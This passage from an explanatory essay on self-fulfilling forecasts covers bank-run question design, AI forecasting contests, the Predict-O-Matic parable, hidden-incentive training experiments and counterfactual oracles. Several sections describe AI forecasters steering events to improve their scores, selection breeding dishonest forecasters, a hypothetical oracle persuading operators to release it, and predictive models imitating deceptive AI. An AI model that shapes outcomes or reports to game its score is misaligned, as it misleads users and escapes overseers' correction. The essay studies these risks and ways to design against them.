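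This experiment compares publication with silence, so it doesn't measure the slope of f. To estimate the slope, the organiser has to publish different numbers for similar events. The organiser can do this honestly by running two equally good forecasting models and, when they disagree, choosing at random which forecast to publish. If the forecasts differ by 10 points and the slope is 0.5, the events should happen 5 points more often when the higher forecast is published. Detecting that difference would take about 3,100 questions on events with chances near 50%. With a slope of 0.1, it would take about 78,000. Rasooly and Rozzi's 817 markets were far too few to show whether their five-point price changes affected events.

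An agency that forecasts traffic every morning can collect this much data. Runs on large banks are too rare to provide it, and frightening depositors for an experiment would be hard to defend.

### One bad question rewritten

The question "Will bank X suffer a run this month?" has three faults: it doesn't define a run, depositors can read the forecast while they still have time to withdraw their money, and a bettor could start a rumour. The table shows three ways to rewrite it, with a run defined as a 20% fall in deposits.

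| Rewritten question | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Will bank X's deposits on 30 June be at least 20% lower than on 31 March, according to its report to regulators? (Forecasts stay sealed until the report appears.) | The risk to the bank when the forecast has no audience | Any warning to depositors |
| What share of the 100 largest regional banks will have deposits on 30 June at least 20% lower than on 31 March? | The risk across the banking system | Any information about bank X in particular |
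| If a newspaper publishes a 5%, 20% or 50% chance on 1 April that bank X's deposits will fall this far by 30 June, what is the chance that they will? (Only a closed group sees the question.) | How strongly depositors would react to a forecast | A check on the answers for numbers that the newspaper doesn't publish |

All three versions miss a run that starts and reverses between the two dates. Sealing the forecasts in the first version doesn't stop a bettor from spreading a rumour, so the organiser would have to cap positions or use forecasters with no money at stake.

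The second version is the safest for a public site, provided the payment rule is also right. If a contract pays $1 multiplied by the share of banks affected, starting a run on one bank adds only one cent to its value. If the contract instead pays $1 when the share is above 3%, and three banks are already affected, a run on a fourth raises its value from zero to $1.

### Grading a warning that people heeded

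The zoologists whose 80% warning helped save the snow leopard received a Brier penalty of 0.64. They could instead have published two forecasts, 80% if governments added no new protection and 20% if they did. After governments acted, an organiser would have scored only the second forecast, and the penalty would have been 0.04.

This is fairer to the zoologists, but it does not test their warning. A colleague who had said 20% with or without protection would also score 0.04, although that forecast would have given governments no reason to act. An alarmist who had said 99% without protection and 20% with it would get the same score. If alarming forecasts always prompt action, nobody checks them, and forecasters can exaggerate without penalty.

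When little is at stake, an organisation can test a forecaster by deliberately ignoring a few warnings. Suppose a company's forecaster gives many of its photocopiers an 80% chance of breaking down within a month unless serviced. The company picks five of these at random and doesn't service them. If the forecaster is right and the copiers fail independently, the probability that at least three break down is 94%. If each copier's true chance of breaking down is only 20%, that probability is 6%.

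Nobody should test a warning about a species or a bridge this way, but an inspection can sometimes provide evidence instead. An engineer who warns that a bridge may collapse can also forecast how much corrosion inspectors will find in its cables. The city can close the bridge and still check the corrosion forecast, although heavy corrosion wouldn't prove that the bridge was about to fall.

If no such evidence exists, the organiser should leave the 80% forecast unscored and record that governments acted on it. Scoring it as an ordinary miss would give zoologists a reason to understate the next danger.

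## AI forecasters that can influence what they predict

In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. On 20 August, a bot was leading and people were second and third, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots, and had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

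Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 comparison still individually outscored every bot.

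The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems. Always answering 50% would score 50, and always being certain and right would score 100. The superforecasters answered questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

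These contests measure accuracy. They don't measure whether a forecast changed the event it described.

### One model with many readers

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a forecast from a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small range of questions. But anyone can now ask an AI forecaster about any bank, and some of the answers are public. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts.

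Some AI forecasts go only to the person who asked. If thousands of depositors each ask whether their bank is safe, and one model tells them all that the bank has a 30% chance of failing, this may hurt the bank as much as a newspaper printing the same forecast. But outsiders can't see the model's answers, so they would have trouble working out how much those answers contributed to a run.

A single website has little influence on an election when voters see many different forecasts. If a few models produce most of those forecasts, the forecasts will tend to move together, and a change in one model will have more effect. The models' mistakes will also be similar. If 100 forecasters are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7 points, and adding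 more forecasters barely reduces the error.

In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, much worse than the team of the ten best bots. Including weaker bots could explain the larger team's lower score, so the result doesn't show how similar the bots' errors were.

Copies of one model can also weaken the protection that many small forecasters provide. The earlier market had ten equal traders, a correct forecast of 80% and a slope of 0.25. Its price settled at 81% because each trader had little influence. If the traders are copies of one model and follow causal decision theory, each takes the other nine forecasts as given, and the price is still 81%. But if they follow evidential decision theory, each reasons that the other nine will report whatever it reports. It then counts their influence as its own and reports 95%, as a single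 forecaster would.

An AI forecaster can also pass a market's mistakes on to its users. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI forecast anchored to market prices moves whenever the market does, while human superforecasters can ignore an overreaction. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose an event has a 40% chance and a manipulator pushes its price to 60 cents. A model that averages its own estimate of 40% with the price reports 50%. A trader who relies on the model then thinks the price is 10 cents too high instead of 20, and has less reason to correct it.

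To exploit its influence deliberately, a forecaster has to estimate what would happen after each forecast it could publish, which requires conditional forecasting. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

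The institute is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can load the same saved game many times, change one thing and observe how often each outcome follows. Nobody can do this with a real election. In principle, researchers could use the same method to measure a response function by changing only the forecast that the players see.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In the short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019), Demski imagines a forecasting system built only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes several ways the system changes the world. When it predicts that shares will rise or fall, they do. It also does better when life becomes easier to predict, even if life gets worse. The narrator thinks of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever,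 because an outcome that never changes is easy to forecast.

Both problems follow from the mathematics of scoring, because a curve can have several fixed points and the Brier score gives better scores to forecasts of predictable events. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point about power, that you can only be certain where somebody will be tomorrow if you are able to put them there.

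The story also suggests that training could produce a system with aims of its own. One part of the Predict-O-Matic has come to think strategically, and training preserves it because it usually improves the predictions. That part can therefore make a few predictions worse for some other purpose without being trained away. This is conjecture, and the story offers no evidence that training has produced such a system.

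*Real-Life Examples* describes parallels in human institutions. Governments promoted permanent surnames partly to know whom they could tax and conscript, which made their populations easier to predict. A forecast made in the summer of 2014 put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. It proved far too high, but people later credited it with helping to trigger the international response.

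A system could make self-fulfilling predictions without having a detailed model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a system whose only model of itself is that its predictions always seem to come true. This amounts to assuming that f(p) = p, as in Bob's leap across the chasm. Under that assumption, a prediction of 0% or 100% has the best expected Brier score.

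Stuart Armstrong gives an example in which the only accurate prediction is far from what would have happened without one. A donor who can give up to £2 million has already written a cheque for £1 million but, before handing it over, asks the recipient to predict the gift. If the donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, only a prediction of zero can come true. If the donor gives £1 more, up to the limit, only a prediction of £2 million can. Most other predictions miss by £1, so a forecaster who kept correcting that small error would seem almost perfect while the predictions moved to one end of the range.

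Armstrong accepts that real donors rarely behave like this, and expects larger effects when a prediction makes people try something new. Suppose the owner of a profitable company asks a trusted AI to predict next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner may conclude that disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction correct.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a related concern about language models. They treat such a model as a predictor that a user steers by supplying the start of a document. For example, a user might supply the title page of a research paper dated ten years ahead and let the model predict the rest. If the model predicts that AI systems will write most research by then, it will produce what such a system would write. If it also predicts that those systems will be deceptive, the paper may be deceptive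 too. Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing the opening text carefully so that the model predicts the work of trustworthy people. Despite the risks, they consider this one of the safer ways to get useful work from advanced models.

The donor and Predict-O-Matic examples both depend on the forecast having a very strong influence on the outcome. Each extra pound in the donor prediction adds a pound to the gift, a slope of 1. The slope for a close election is probably far smaller, so repeated corrections would lead to the single correct forecast instead of to an extreme. The company owner example is a more realistic danger, because one person who trusts the forecast can change the outcome completely.

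### What training rewards

Whether a real system would try to influence events depends partly on how its developers train it. Training on events that have already happened, as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, does not reward influence, but it can still teach a model how forecasts affect outcomes. For example, if the training data include banks that failed after alarming forecasts, the model may learn to estimate f.

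If developers train a model on live questions, its influence on the outcomes can affect its score. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed through a series of small experiments that whether a model learns to use such influence depends on the training method. They call an incentive hidden if a learning program behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

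In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each zero on average, and its penalty was the squared error. The best forecast was zero for both. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number was certain to be zero in the next round. The program could therefore make the next round easier by predicting just over 0.5, which added about 0.25 to its expected penalty in the current round.

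Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this, since each update used only the current error. The researchers then trained groups of programs side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs then learned to predict more than 0.5, especially in large groups with frequent replacement. The scoring formula was the same as before, but replacement favoured programs that had made their own future predictions easier.

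In another test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its reward by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. The researchers rewarded each program only for the current round, so it should have defected, but selection again led programs to cooperate.

Even without selection, Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good rewards produced by cooperating in the previous round. The program wrongly attributed those rewards to its current move.

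Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose program predicted which articles people would click. Seeing an article made simulated users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Programs trained with selection became accurate sooner, but they also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. Above 60% accuracy, programs trained with selection had changed their users more than equally accurate programs trained without it.

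To fix this, the researchers moved each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that its influence benefited whichever program came next. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

The researchers built the opportunity for influence into every environment, and the programs were tiny compared with a language model. The experiments therefore show that selection can bring out such an incentive, but not how often it would do so in a real forecasting company.

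In an invented example, a company publishes forecasts from two versions of its model, each on a similar set of 300 questions, and keeps the version with the better average Brier score. The correct public forecast is always 80%. One version reports 80%, and the other reports whatever maximises its expected score. If the slope is 0.25, meaning that each point added to the forecast raises the event's probability by 0.25 points, the company will keep the dishonest version about 68% of the time. If the slope is 0.05, it will do so about 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Repeated selection could therefore make a forecaster dishonest on questions where influence is strong, while having almost no effect elsewhere.

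A bot gains less from influencing events in a contest like the Metaculus Cup, because the entrants answer the same questions and making an event more predictable also helps the bot's rivals.

None of this evidence shows a deployed AI forecaster steering an outcome. Accuracy contests could not reveal such steering, because an event that a forecast has made more predictable looks the same as an easy question.

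A more direct test would be to ask a model the same question twice, telling it once that the public will read the answer and once that nobody will. An honest model could answer differently each time. For the nervous bank, where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the correct answers are 20% if the forecast is public and 10% if it is secret. But answers of 10% in secret and 0% in public would be suspicious, because 0% is the public forecast with the best expected Brier score.

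### An oracle scored only when nobody reads the answer

Developers could also arrange the scoring so that an AI forecaster never gains by influencing the outcome. In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed, as a worst case, that an oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and could write an answer that would persuade people to release it from their control. They designed a "counterfactual oracle" that would gain nothing by writing that answer.

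Suppose somebody asks the oracle for the probability that a bank will fail by June. The oracle records its answer before anyone can see it. A random device then hides the answer with a probability of, say, 2%.

If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system waits until June, checks whether the bank failed and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before reading its answer. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which events in the world where people read the answer can't affect the oracle's reward.

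The table compares ordinary scoring with this method for the nervous bank, which has a 10% chance of failure if nobody sees a forecast.

| Forecast | Expected Brier penalty if the public reads it | Expected Brier penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.73 |

With ordinary scoring, the forecaster does best by publishing 0%, while the counterfactual oracle does best by answering 10%, the true chance when nobody reads the answer. The operators score only 2% of answers, which reduces the oracle's average penalty per question to a fiftieth of the figure in the last column but doesn't change its best answer. The oracle must not be able to influence the random device, because unscored answers have no penalty and it would try to avoid being scored.

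The main drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Once the operators publish the 10% forecast, the bank's chance of failure rises to 15%, so the forecast is no longer correct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure if people did. A company that would have made 6 without a public forecast made 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The only correct public forecast for that company was 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

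This drawback can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. Someone who asks about the risk of an epidemic may want to know what would happen if nobody reacted, so that they can react. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

The method also produces few scored cases. If an oracle answers 5,000 questions a year and the operators hide 2% of the answers, it can learn from only 100 outcomes. Hiding 20% would give it 1,000, but its users would lose a fifth of their answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the operators never have to withhold a real answer, because answers are hidden only in the world model the system uses to choose what to say. The quality of the answers then depends on how accurately that model represents a world without them.

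Some questions are hard to score even when the AI's answer is hidden. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment in those cases too, or there will be no result to score the answer against. The automatic scoring system must also be secure against tampering.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the answers to a short list that people consider safe. This prevents the oracle from writing a long persuasive message, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because people read every answer. If the oracle has to name the stock that will rise most next week, investors may buy whichever stock it names.

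Hiding one oracle's answer also achieves little if another oracle answers the same question in public. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first could predict how people will react to the second's answer. This would be hard to avoid with a widely used model. Suppose ten companies run copies of one model, and one company hides its forecast for the nervous bank while the other nine publish theirs, so depositors react to those nine. If each copy treats the others' forecasts as fixed, all ten settle on 20%, which is the correct chance once the forecasts are published but not the chance if there were no forecasts. If each copy predicts that the others will report the same number it does, all ten do best by reporting 0%, as they would under ordinary scoring.
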